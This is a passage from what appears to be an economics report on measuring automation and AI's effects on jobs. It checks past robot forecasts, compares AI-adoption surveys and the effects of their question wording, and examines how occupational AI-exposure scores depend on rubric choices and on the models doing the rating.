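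To properly separate real differences between countries from the effects of research choices, researchers would have to apply one method to several countries, using the same industries, years and treatment of missing data. The remaining differences in the estimates would be a better guide to real ones. Meta-analyses can only approximate this by checking whether studies with certain features tend to report higher or lower effects.

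### Two forecasts and what followed

Forecasts based on robot data can be wrong about how many robots there will be or about how much each robot affects jobs. Enough time has passed to check the predicted number of robots in two well-known cases.

In their 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their estimates to two Boston Consulting Group scenarios for the decade to 2025. In the aggressive scenario, the world's robot stock would quadruple, which they translated into 5.25 more robots per 1,000 American workers and a fall of 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points in the share of people with jobs. In the cautious scenario, the stock would rise less than threefold and the share would fall by 0.54 to 1 percentage point, which implies about 3 more robots per 1,000 workers.

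The worldwide part of the forecast proved accurate. The working paper put the global stock at 1.5 to 1.75 million robots and cited a range of 4 to 6 million for 2025. The IFR's figure for 2025 is 5 million, about three times the earlier stock.

The American part was far too high. The International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) gives 393,700 robots in American factories in 2024. Adding the roughly 38,000 installed in 2025, and assuming none were retired, gives at most 432,000, or 2.7 robots per 1,000 workers in a workforce of about 160 million. The entire American stock is therefore about half the increase in the aggressive scenario and smaller than the increase in the cautious one.

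The actual increase was even smaller. If quadrupling adds 5.25 robots per 1,000 workers, the starting level must have been 1.75. From that level, the increase was about 1 robot per 1,000 workers. It was just under 2 if the stock is divided by the roughly 120 million people who worked in 1990, the base year Acemoglu and Restrepo use elsewhere.

| 2015 to 2025 | Cautious scenario | Aggressive scenario | Outcome |
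|---|---|---|---|
| World robot stock | Less than threefold | Fourfold | About threefold |
| Extra robots per 1,000 US workers | About 3 | 5.25 | 1 to 2 |
| Change in share of people with jobs (points) | −0.54 to −1 | −0.94 to −1.76 | −0.2 to −0.6 if the estimated effect held |

The mistake was to assume that American factories would add robots at the same pace as the rest of the world, when much of the growth took place in China. The global forecast was correct, but the estimate of US job losses based on it was several times too large, even before counting any error in the estimated effect of each robot on jobs.

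The overall employment rate cannot show whether that effect held, because the pandemic and an ageing population also changed the rate. There is some reason to doubt that it did. The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes the growth in American installations in 2025 to food companies and non-manufacturing industries, while installations by car makers fell by 1 percent. A robot that packs food may not replace as many workers as one that welded cars in the 1990s. Acemoglu and Restrepo also warned that the effect could change as robots became more common.

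In 2019, the consultancy Oxford Economics forecast that robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030. Writing for the firm in *AI and robots in 2025*, Lambert (2024) judged that its prediction of rapid adoption was "on target". He cited the IFR's figures for robot density, which he said had surged in countries such as China and South Korea. At the time, the IFR's figure for China was still about three times too high. Density had grown, but it doesn't measure how many people lost their jobs, and Lambert gives no figure for that.

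The world had about 2.4 million robots in 2018 and 5 million in 2025. If the stock keeps growing at 9 percent a year, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 7.7 million in 2030, 5.3 million more than in 2018. Each additional robot would then have to displace 3.8 manufacturing workers to reach the forecast's 20 million. That is more than Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate of 3.3 jobs per robot, which covers the whole economy and not just manufacturing.

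If each robot displaces 3.3 workers, the stock would have to reach about 8.5 million for the forecast of 20 million lost jobs to hold, which would take growth of 11 percent a year from 2025. That growth is possible, so adoption alone does not rule the forecast out. The effect per robot is more uncertain. At one job per robot, the same stock would displace about 6 million workers, and if the rest of the world resembled Japan, employment would rise. The robot count in 2030 will show only whether the predicted adoption happened. Checking the forecast of job losses will require an estimate of how many manufacturing jobs there would have been without the robots.

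## Surveys of firms and workers about AI use

Robot statistics start with suppliers' records. Most AI statistics come instead from asking firms and workers, and forecasters rely mainly on four surveys.

| Survey | Who answers | Question | Period | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS (US Census Bureau) | Anyone who can answer for the firm | Did the business use AI in any of its business functions? | Last two weeks | Each firm counts once |
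| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Do you use generative AI for your job? | None stated | Each worker counts once |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Which of seven AI technologies does the firm use? | Current use | By number of employees |
| Eurostat's enterprise survey | The manager responsible for IT | Which of eight AI technologies does the firm use? | Current use | Each firm counts once |

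The Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million employers and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives the questionnaire every twelve weeks. Around 20,000 firms answered each round at the end of 2025. Because consecutive rounds reach different firms, the measured adoption rate can change even if no firm changes its behaviour, so Allen averages four rounds to smooth it.

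The Real-Time Population Survey recruits from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who signed up online. The economists who run the survey weight the answers to match official data on age, education, occupation and other characteristics. People who take online surveys may still be more comfortable with software than others of the same age and education. But the survey's figure for ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that recruited people from randomly selected addresses and included those without internet access.

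In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered the AI questions in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. More than a quarter worked at firms with at least 250 employees, though less than 1 percent of American firms are that large. Eurostat's 2025 survey covered 157,000 firms but left out those with fewer than ten employees.

### Why 18, 41 and 78 percent can all be right

In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI according to the BTOS, 41 percent of workers used it according to the worker survey, and 78 percent of employees worked at firms that used it according to the executive survey. All three figures can be right because they measure different things.

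The surveys also define AI differently. The worker survey covers only generative AI, while the executive survey includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning on company data. According to Allen, 54 percent of employees worked at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. That is not far above the 41 percent of workers who said they used generative AI themselves.

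Weighting firms by employment explains only part of the gap between the two firm surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a BTOS rate of only 32 percent even with these weights. Removing them from the executive survey lowers its rate only from 78 to 69 percent, partly because its sample contains so many large firms. Both weighted rates describe the share of employees at firms that use AI, so they can both be right only if "use" means something different in each survey.

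Listing specific technologies in a survey question probably raises reported AI adoption, at least to some extent. The Bureau designed its original question to capture significant use, and Allen suggests that firms may still read the current one that way. An executive who sees "text generation" on a list may tick it because a few employees use a chatbot. But the list cannot explain all of the difference between surveys. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared two surveys of German firms that used similar lists of technologies. AI adoption was 26 percent in Eurostat's survey and 65 percent in the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Bick and colleagues suspect that the executive surveys include too many large firms. They also point out that executives are asked about their own AI use first, which may lead them to confuse it with their firm's.

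The worker survey suggests that the BTOS figure is too low. It finds that 41 percent of workers use AI, but only 32 percent work at firms that report using it. Even if every employee at those firms uses AI, at least 9 percent of all workers must use it while working elsewhere. Some of them work for the government, which the BTOS does not cover. If a more realistic 60 percent of employees at the reporting firms use AI, they make up 19 percent of all workers, and AI users elsewhere make up another 22 percent. Firms and public bodies are unlikely to have missed that much use or considered it too minor to report. The true share of employees at firms with some AI use is probably well above 32 percent, though it may be below 78 percent.

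### The newest readings

The BTOS rate reached 25.0 percent in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census figures from the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied. The rate in the worker survey was 45 percent in May 2026. The Survey of Business Uncertainty had included a question about AI only once when Allen wrote in April 2026, so its figure here remains 78 percent. Eurostat's figure for early 2025 is 20 percent of EU firms.

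The Census Bureau now surveys workers as well. In March 2026, 55 percent said they had used AI for at least one of 11 listed work tasks, such as searching for information or writing, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count*. The figure in the Real-Time Population Survey two months later was 45 percent. The difference nearly disappears for recent use. Of the workers who had used AI for a listed task, 70 percent had done so in the previous week, or about 39 percent of all workers. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure for weekly use in the second quarter was also 39 percent. The task list therefore seems to have added mostly occasional users, who might answer no to a general question but remember one search or one email when they see the task listed.

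### How a change of wording nearly doubled the BTOS rate

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions" and kept the rest of the question. The measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent.

Very little of this increase can have been real growth. A government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November interrupted the survey, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so firms had some extra time to adopt AI between the old question and the new one. But under the old wording, the rate had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September, a pace that would have added less than one point in two months. Nearly all of the increase came from firms that already used AI outside production.

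Evidence from Europe shows how much the old question could miss. According to the St. Louis Fed, 21 percent of EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35 percent in marketing and sales and 31 percent in organising business processes. American firms answered similarly when the Bureau added detailed questions in the winter of 2025–26. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 52 percent of AI users reported using it for sales and marketing, and production was among the least common uses.

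The change in wording affected some industries more than others. Allen found that the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47 percent, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159 percent, in manufacturing. This implies that professional services firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old wording, and less than three times as likely under the new one. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce its service, whereas a furniture maker that writes advertisements with AI is not using it to make furniture. A researcher who wants one continuous series therefore cannot multiply all the old figures by the same number. Anyone who joins the two series without an adjustment will mistake the change in wording for rapid growth.

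Adoption has also grown under the new wording, from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. This real growth over almost eleven months added about as many points as the change of wording had added at once.

The Bureau then changed the question again. Willison noticed that since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because of an executive order. It also replaced examples such as "machine learning" and "voice recognition" with uses such as data analysis, marketing and customer service. The unfamiliar name could make some firms answer no, and the more practical examples could remind others of tools they use. The first two readings after the change were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, close to the 24.6 percent before it. The changes therefore seem to have had little overall effect on the national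 rate so far, though the effects of the name and the examples may have offset each other.

### Predicting the American rate from European data

Eurostat asks firms whether they use AI at all and whether they use it in production. In countries where more firms use it in production, more use it for any purpose. Bick and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how many American firms would have reported using AI if the BTOS had asked about use for any purpose. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms reported using AI in production, which in Europe would correspond to 34 percent using it for any purpose. The BTOS rate of 10 percent in October 2025 would correspond to 45.4 percent.

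The Bureau broadened its question a month later, and 17 percent of firms reported using AI. The narrow wording therefore explains only part of why the BTOS rate was so low. Firm size does not explain the rest, because a similar gap remains when Bick and colleagues leave out firms with fewer than ten employees.

The format of the question may affect measured adoption. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has a single question with a few examples, so managers have to decide what counts as AI. Eurostat counts a firm as a user if it ticks any of eight listed technologies, including speech recognition and text mining. In a BTOS supplement in the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau listed 18 technologies and also found higher adoption than with its standard question. However, the supplement covered the previous six months instead of two weeks, which could explain some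 of the difference.

When a survey lists AI technologies, a firm that uses only an unlisted one counts as a non-user. Eurostat added AI that generates images, video and sound to its list in 2025, so some of the rise in the EU rate from 14 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025 may come from firms that were already using such tools. Lists also pick up trivial uses more easily, so they are better for finding out whether a firm uses AI than whether AI matters there.

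The prediction may be too high. Eurostat asks about production only after a firm has reported using AI, and it lists marketing, accounting and other functions as separate choices. American firms weren't given these choices, so some that used AI only in marketing may have said yes to the question about "producing goods or services". The two predictions imply that each additional percentage point of production use goes with nearly four points of use for any purpose. If only 4 of the 7 percent used AI in production as Eurostat counts it, the prediction would fall from 34 to about 23 percent.

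### Is the United States ahead of Europe?

The answer depends on the survey question as well as on actual use.

| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI, early 2026 | 43% | 32% |
| Firms using AI, each survey's main question, early 2025 | 7% | 20% |
| Firms using AI in production, early 2025 | 7% | 4% |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, early 2025 | 34% (predicted) | 20% |

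American workers are more likely than European workers to use AI, and American firms are also ahead of European firms when the figures for both cover AI used in production. In the main figures from the two firm surveys, European firms appear almost three times as likely to use AI as American firms, but the American figure covers AI used in production and the European figure covers AI used for any purpose.

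The worker comparison is more reliable because Bick and colleagues asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same question at the same time. European rates ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in the United Kingdom. The American lead was larger in time spent using AI. American workers used it for 5.2 percent of their working hours, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

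Differences in the workforce and in firms, such as occupation, industry and firm size, account for 55 percent of the gap in worker adoption. Together with whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they account for nearly all of it. This does not prove that encouragement would close the gap, since employers may encourage AI use where staff already find it useful.

Even with the broader BTOS question, it is unclear whether US or EU firms are ahead in AI use. The question's first result, 17 percent, was below the EU's 20 percent from early 2025, and its latest, 25 percent, is above it. But the two surveys still differ in format, respondents and minimum firm size, and the EU figure is more than a year and a half older than the latest BTOS result.

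### Asking workers about specific tasks

A national adoption rate doesn't show which tasks people use AI for. Bick and colleagues measured adoption by task in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026. About 13,900 workers gave their occupation and were shown its ten most important tasks, according to O*NET. They marked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used AI also marked the tasks it regularly helped them with. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers who use AI for it, among those who perform it.

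| Highest adoption | Rate | Lowest adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Occupations* | | | |
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | Animal caretakers | 5% |
| Information security analysts | 85% | Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| *Tasks* | | | |
| Reading documents for technical information | 61% | Driving trucks or other vehicles at work sites | 0% |
| Preparing research reports | 61% | Collecting biological specimens from patients | 0% |

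The economists call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80 percent of occupations have adoption rates above 20 percent, but no task has a rate above 70 percent. An occupation can have a higher rate than any of its tasks because different workers use AI for different tasks. If one accountant uses it to write reports and another to check data, both count as users in their occupation, but each task has only one user.

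Exposure scores only partly predict these rates. Across occupations, the six scores in the comparison explain from less than 1 percent to 53 percent of the variation in adoption. Across tasks, the three available scores explain 7 to 44 percent. The scores that assume more capable AI predict adoption better at both levels.

The gaps between exposure and adoption are largest in office work. Based on one of the scores, the predicted share of receptionists using AI is 54 percent, but the actual share is 8 percent. For customer service representatives, the predicted share is 61 percent and the actual share is 30 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, standardised procedures and a lack of technical skills limit these workers' use of AI. Another possible explanation is that AI answers callers before they reach a receptionist, so the employer uses AI but the receptionist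 doesn't report using it.

Adoption also varies widely among people who do the same work. The task itself explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether workers use AI for it. Task and worker together explain 44 percent, since some people use AI for much of their job and others for none of it. Experience seems to be part of the reason. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had already used it six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks on average than newer users in similar jobs. Early adopters may simply be keener on AI, but two further tests with instrumental variables also suggest that using it for one purpose leads people to use it for others. If so, adoption within occupations could keep rising even if the technology stopped improving.

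These task rates are closer to what forecasters need than a national adoption rate. But they measure the share of workers who use AI for a task, not the share of work done with it, so multiplying them by exposure would tend to overstate how much work people do with AI.

### Why the task survey and chat logs disagree

Unlike surveys, usage logs do not depend on people remembering which tasks they did with AI, but Bick and colleagues found little agreement between their survey and published logs. The correlation between each task's share of AI use in the survey and its share in the logs was 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. The logs also agreed little with one another, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.38.

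One reason is that logs count conversations or messages, which depend on three things:

**chats about a task = amount of the task in the economy × adoption rate × chats per use**

Suppose scheduling makes up 10 percent of all work, 20 percent of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes one chat. Programming makes up 2 percent of work, half the programmers use AI, and each use takes ten chats. Programming will then produce five times as many chats as scheduling, even though AI assists with half as much of it. Each platform's users also differ from the workforce as a whole, which further distorts each task's share of chats.

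Classification probably matters even more. O*NET describes much work by its purpose, whereas a chat often shows only a basic activity. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data, O*NET would count this as researching a topic in her field. Software that classifies the chat alone may label it data analysis, which O*NET does not list as a task for economics professors. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1 percent of the OpenAI data but 0.1 percent of AI use in the survey, because only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. For all other workers, editing counts as part of another task, such as preparing a report.

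The survey could also be wrong where it disagrees with the logs, because workers could choose only from ten tasks. A nurse who used AI to write an email might have had nowhere to record it. The survey is better suited to measuring adoption by occupation, and the logs to showing basic activities such as writing or programming. When the economists grouped the 332 task categories into 37, the correlation between the logs and the survey rose to 0.54 for both OpenAI and Anthropic but only to 0.21 for Microsoft, so detailed classification explains only part of the disagreement.

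### Errors that better questions cannot remove

In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI, and the Census Bureau keeps them in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. In health care and social assistance, for example, 27.6 percent of businesses said in early October 2026 that they used AI and 63.0 percent said they did not, according to Kent Applied, which leaves 9.4 percent who did not know. If these businesses use AI as often as the others do, the true rate is 30.5 percent. If all of them use it, the rate is 37 percent. Managers who wrongly believe that nobody at their firm uses AI are a bigger problem, because they answer no and nothing in the data identifies them.

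Workers and executives may also misreport their AI use. When chatbots were new and many companies worried about security, employees had reason to hide that they used them. Now, Allen suggests, senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The same survey could therefore have understated adoption in 2023 and overstated it in 2026, which would exaggerate growth. There is no direct evidence of how large this bias is. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives seem more optimistic than their staff about AI's effect on productivity. Executives also expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expect an increase of 0.5 percent. But these differences could reflect what each group knows about the firm's plans as much as a wish to impress.

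Workers may also overlook AI built into other software. As software companies add AI to more products, this unnoticed use could grow faster than reported use, and surveys would then understate both the level of adoption and its growth.

Small samples are the most serious limit on research into particular jobs. Bick and colleagues publish adoption rates for occupations and tasks with as few as 20 observations. If 12 of 20 workers in an occupation use AI, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent. If none of 20 workers uses AI for a task, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

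This is a reason for caution about the most surprising results. The survey found that 61 percent of construction equipment operators used AI, compared with the 20 percent predicted from their exposure score. The economists suggest these workers' autonomy as an explanation, but a small sample could also produce such a figure, as could the online panel if equipment operators who take online surveys are unusually interested in technology. The overall ranking of occupations is more reliable than individual rates, since occupations' adoption rates in November 2025 had correlations of about 0.8 with those in the other three rounds. However, a bias that affected every round in the same way would not lower those correlations.

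Adding AI questions to a larger government survey would help. The Current Population Survey, the main official survey of American workers, had about eleven times as many employed respondents over the same four months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes such questions but warns that the sample would still be too small to reliably analyse AI's effects on subgroups of workers within occupations. To learn whether AI affects young programmers differently from experienced ones, for example, researchers would need payroll records or another much larger source.

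## Scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI

To produce an exposure score, researchers judge whether AI could speed up each of an occupation's tasks and combine the judgements into a single number. The scores cover even occupations with too few survey respondents. Small changes in method can change whether millions of workers count as exposed.

### How a score is made

The standard exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly from OpenAI, took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time each one takes without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately categorised the tasks. The team then calculated three versions of the score, α, β and ζ, which give different credit to tasks that need extra software.

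| Category | Meaning | Credit in α | Credit in β | Credit in ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | AI saves less than half the time, or lowers quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone can halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2, exposure through software | Software built on the model could halve the time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Raters marked tasks that depend on images as E3, which the team merged with E2. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

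**score = sum over tasks of (weight of the task × credit for its category)**

Public relations specialists score 66.7 percent under α and 80.6 percent under β in the human ratings. An occupation with 18 equally weighted tasks would get these scores if 12 tasks were E1, five were E2 and one was E0. Its α would be 12/18, and its β would be (12 + 2.5)/18 because β counts each E2 task as half. Under ζ, which counts E2 tasks in full, the same ratings would give 17/18, or 94.4 percent.

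The choice among α, β and ζ matters much more for the whole American workforce. Based on the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3 percent under α, about 19 percent under β and 49 percent under ζ.

An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. If the one unexposed task of the public relations specialists took up half their week and the other 17 shared the rest equally, weighting by time would lower their α from 67 to 35 percent. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on time, so in their main results they gave tasks that O*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of supplemental ones. They acknowledge that ignoring the importance of tasks gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

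### What the score leaves out

A high score does not mean that using AI would be worth the cost. If a small firm would have to spend $50,000 on custom software to save $5,000 of labour a year, the task still counts as exposed. The score also doesn't account for adoption, customer demand, or whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, so a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time and a translator whose employer no longer needs her can have the same score.

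One version of the score, β, contains a hidden assumption about adoption because it gives half credit for E2 tasks. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes this half credit as a scenario in which about half of the possible software integrations spread in the near term. A forecaster who multiplies β by an adoption rate therefore partly counts adoption twice. Suppose 40 percent of an occupation's work is E2, none is E1, and people use AI for a quarter of the exposed work. They then use AI for 10 percent of all the occupation's work, but β is only 20 percent, and multiplying it by the 25 percent adoption rate gives 5 percent.

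### The 47 percent figure

The best-known case of an exposure score being read as a forecast dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Experts labelled the occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended those labels to the rest. The 47 percent is the share of employment in occupations that the model gave a probability of automation above 70 percent.

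Frey and Osborne suggested that these jobs could be automated in perhaps a decade or two, but they did not estimate how many would be. Many readers nevertheless took the figure to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. More Americans have jobs in 2026 than in 2013. So far, this contradicts that reading, but it is weak evidence about whether computers could have done the work, because employment also depends on cost, adoption and demand, which the estimate left out.

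The ranking of occupations has changed as well. Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of −0.58 between Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities and their own scores for exposure to generative AI in Britain. A retraining programme based on the 2013 ranking would have tended to prioritise workers in occupations that now rank low. The two rankings concern different technologies, so both may be right, but the change shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date when a new kind of AI appears.

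### How measurement choices change who counts as exposed

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much such choices matter. They had seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. They varied three things:

- whether the models saw extra context, made up of news and research passages, data on working conditions, and instructions to find the part of the task that takes most time
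- whether the final score was an equal average of the seven models or a weighted one, fitted to recorded use of Anthropic's Claude
- how much credit E2 and E3 tasks received, from none to full

The credit had the largest effect on the number of exposed workers. The table gives the number of Americans, in millions, whose occupations score above 0.5. Both sets of 2026 scores include the extra context.

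| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | GPT-4's 2023 scores | 2026 scores, equal average | 2026 scores, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 count varies more than thirteenfold depending on how much credit tasks in these categories get. The 2026 counts vary less because the newer models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in these categories, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4. Exposure appears to have risen since 2023 on both 2026 counts if these tasks get no credit, and to have fallen on both if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that more data cannot settle how much credit is right, because that depends on what the index is for.

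Using the 2023 ratings, average exposure across American workers is 15 percent with no credit and 56 percent with full credit. The choice of credit alone therefore changes a forecast of job losses almost fourfold.

Rankings are steadier, though not for every choice of credit. The fitted 2026 ranking of occupations has a correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ranking at half credit, but only 0.54 at no credit. Even at half credit, some occupations move a lot. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general pediatricians fall from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. Speech recognition has not become worse since 2023, so court reporters' fall probably reflects the 2026 rubric, which treats most work that depends on real-time personal interaction as unexposed.

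Fitting the scores to Claude use shifts exposure towards better-paid work, where Claude has more users. In the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7 percent under the 2023 scores to 0.5 percent under the fitted ones. In the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. A programme that used the fitted scores to target retraining would send more of its money to high earners.

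Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an index for policy should state these choices and report the main results under the alternatives. They also want readers to be able to inspect individual ratings, and indices to be cheap enough to update regularly. To describe what AI can do, they advise using the scores that are not fitted to Claude use. But their own ratings come from seven fairly small models, which may underestimate what larger ones can do. Each model rated every task only once per version, and no outside experts validated the results.

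### Ratings depend on the model that makes them

Henseke and colleagues gave nine models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai the same instructions and asked them to rate 44 work activities in 25 groups of occupations. They then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their job. The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model.

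The models' average scores varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. The share of jobs above 0.5 varies so much because many jobs score close to that cut-off. If one model scores five jobs at 0.30, 0.38, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, and another scores each of them 0.10 higher, the share above 0.5 rises from zero to 60 percent, although both models rank the jobs identically.

In the British data, rankings from different models correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Running the same model again changed the ranking little, but switching between versions of Google's models changed it about as much as switching between companies did, so a researcher who upgrades to a newer model can get a noticeably different index. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half the time instead of a quarter, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the ranking barely changed.

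In other studies too, exposure scores depended on who or which model did the rating. In *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), the Chinese model GLM gave aircraft and marine technicians a score of 0.62, human experts gave them 0.37 and GPT-4 gave them 0.09. The experts and GPT-4 gave engineers almost the same score. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compared three models. Each gave about 43 to 44 percent of tasks a score of zero, but the level of exposure still depended on the model.

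Human ratings are not an obvious standard to check the models against. Eloundou and colleagues note that their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often judged jobs they had never done. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81 percent of the time, but they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time by chance, because each put only about 15 percent of tasks in that category. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for β.

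Averaging scores from several models reduces their individual errors but cannot remove errors they share. They may well share some, because they were all trained on similar articles about which jobs AI will affect. Comparing the rubric with another method is one way to check. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared rubric scores with scores based on simulations. The two methods closely agreed in linking moderate or high exposure to language skills such as reading and writing. They diverged when high exposure was considered separately, with the simulations spreading it over occupations with more varied skills.

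### Scores from 2023 in late 2026

Eloundou and colleagues had tasks rated for exposure to models in the GPT-3.5 family, and economists still used the resulting scores in 2026. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so one might expect updated scores to be much higher.

Mouchel and colleagues have produced the most direct update. Their rubric, which builds on their earlier paper *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), describes an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software. The results below give half credit for E2 and E3 tasks.

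| Scores | Average task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.35 | 36 million |
| 2026, no context, equal average | 0.47 | 69 million |
| 2026, no context, fitted to Claude use | 0.38 | 50 million |
| 2026, with context, equal average | 0.31 | 39 million |
| 2026, with context, fitted to Claude use | 0.26 | 30 million |

Average exposure either rose by a third or fell by up to a quarter. AI did not lose abilities between 2023 and 2026, so the declines must come from the new method. Henseke and colleagues also found no steady rise. The average rating fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Google's models. It rose from 0.35 to 0.46 across OpenAI's models, then returned to 0.35.

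This is partly because the 2023 scores already counted software that nobody had built yet. When someone builds that software, or a chatbot can do the task without it, the task moves from E2 to E1. If all five of the public relations specialists' E2 tasks moved, their α would rise from 67 to 94 percent and their β from 81 to 94, but their ζ would not change. Progress therefore appears mainly in direct exposure. Counting only E1 tasks, average exposure across American workers rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in the equal-average scores with context, or to 17 percent in the fitted ones.

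In these scores, a task counts fully once AI can halve the time it takes, so the score doesn't rise if a later model can do the whole task alone. That change may matter most for jobs. An occupation could go from using AI as a helpful assistant to needing hardly any workers while its exposure score stayed the same.

### Does exposure predict use?

*From Exposure to Adoption*, whose author was also lead author on *Nine Raters, One Index*, tests exposure scores against face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Of these workers, 12 percent used generative AI at work, ranging from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth to almost 25 percent in the most exposed fifth.

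Exposure was a good predictor of which workers were more likely to use AI but a poor predictor of how many did, since three quarters of the most exposed workers did not use it. Part of the link between exposure and use also reflects the kinds of people and firms found in exposed occupations. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 10.1 percentage points more use, which fell to 4.9 points after controlling for education, computer use, industry and other characteristics. Among workers in the same occupation group, exposure was more likely to translate into use for those with a degree, more abstract work or more say in how their organisation runs. In the most exposed fifth, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupations.

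The share of workers using AI ranged from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Exposure was more strongly linked to use in countries where more workers used AI. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used it. The link was also stronger where more people used computers for most of their working day and, among countries with similar computer use, where more workers received training. Output per worker made almost no difference once computer use was taken into account. These are associations across only 35 countries and don't establish what causes the differences. The study also gives each occupation the same score in every country, although an office clerk in Kosovo may do different tasks from one in Luxembourg.

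Survey respondents also reported whether technology had removed any of their tasks or created new ones. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report lost tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to try AI. To separate this from the effect of AI use itself, the study compared broad occupation groups across countries, using exposure combined with each country's general level of AI use as an instrument. It found no detectable effect on lost or new tasks.

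That is weak evidence that AI had no effect. For every 10-point rise in AI use, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of 4 points in the share of workers reporting new tasks. The interviews also took place when few Europeans used AI at work and the models were much weaker.

### The case for exposure scores

Despite these problems, exposure scores have advantages over adoption data. They cover occupations too small for any survey, and they do not depend on who has already adopted AI, which matters when AI replaces people. If a company moves its customer calls to an AI system and dismisses most of its agents, a survey of the remaining agents may find little AI use, but the occupation's exposure score stays high.

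Researchers can also set the scores before any effects on jobs appear. An economist who chose a ranking in 2023 could not have picked it to fit the job losses of 2025, and those losses could not have influenced the ratings. Scores weighted by actual use lack this protection because, as Yin and Ogut show, the scores change as a platform attracts different users.

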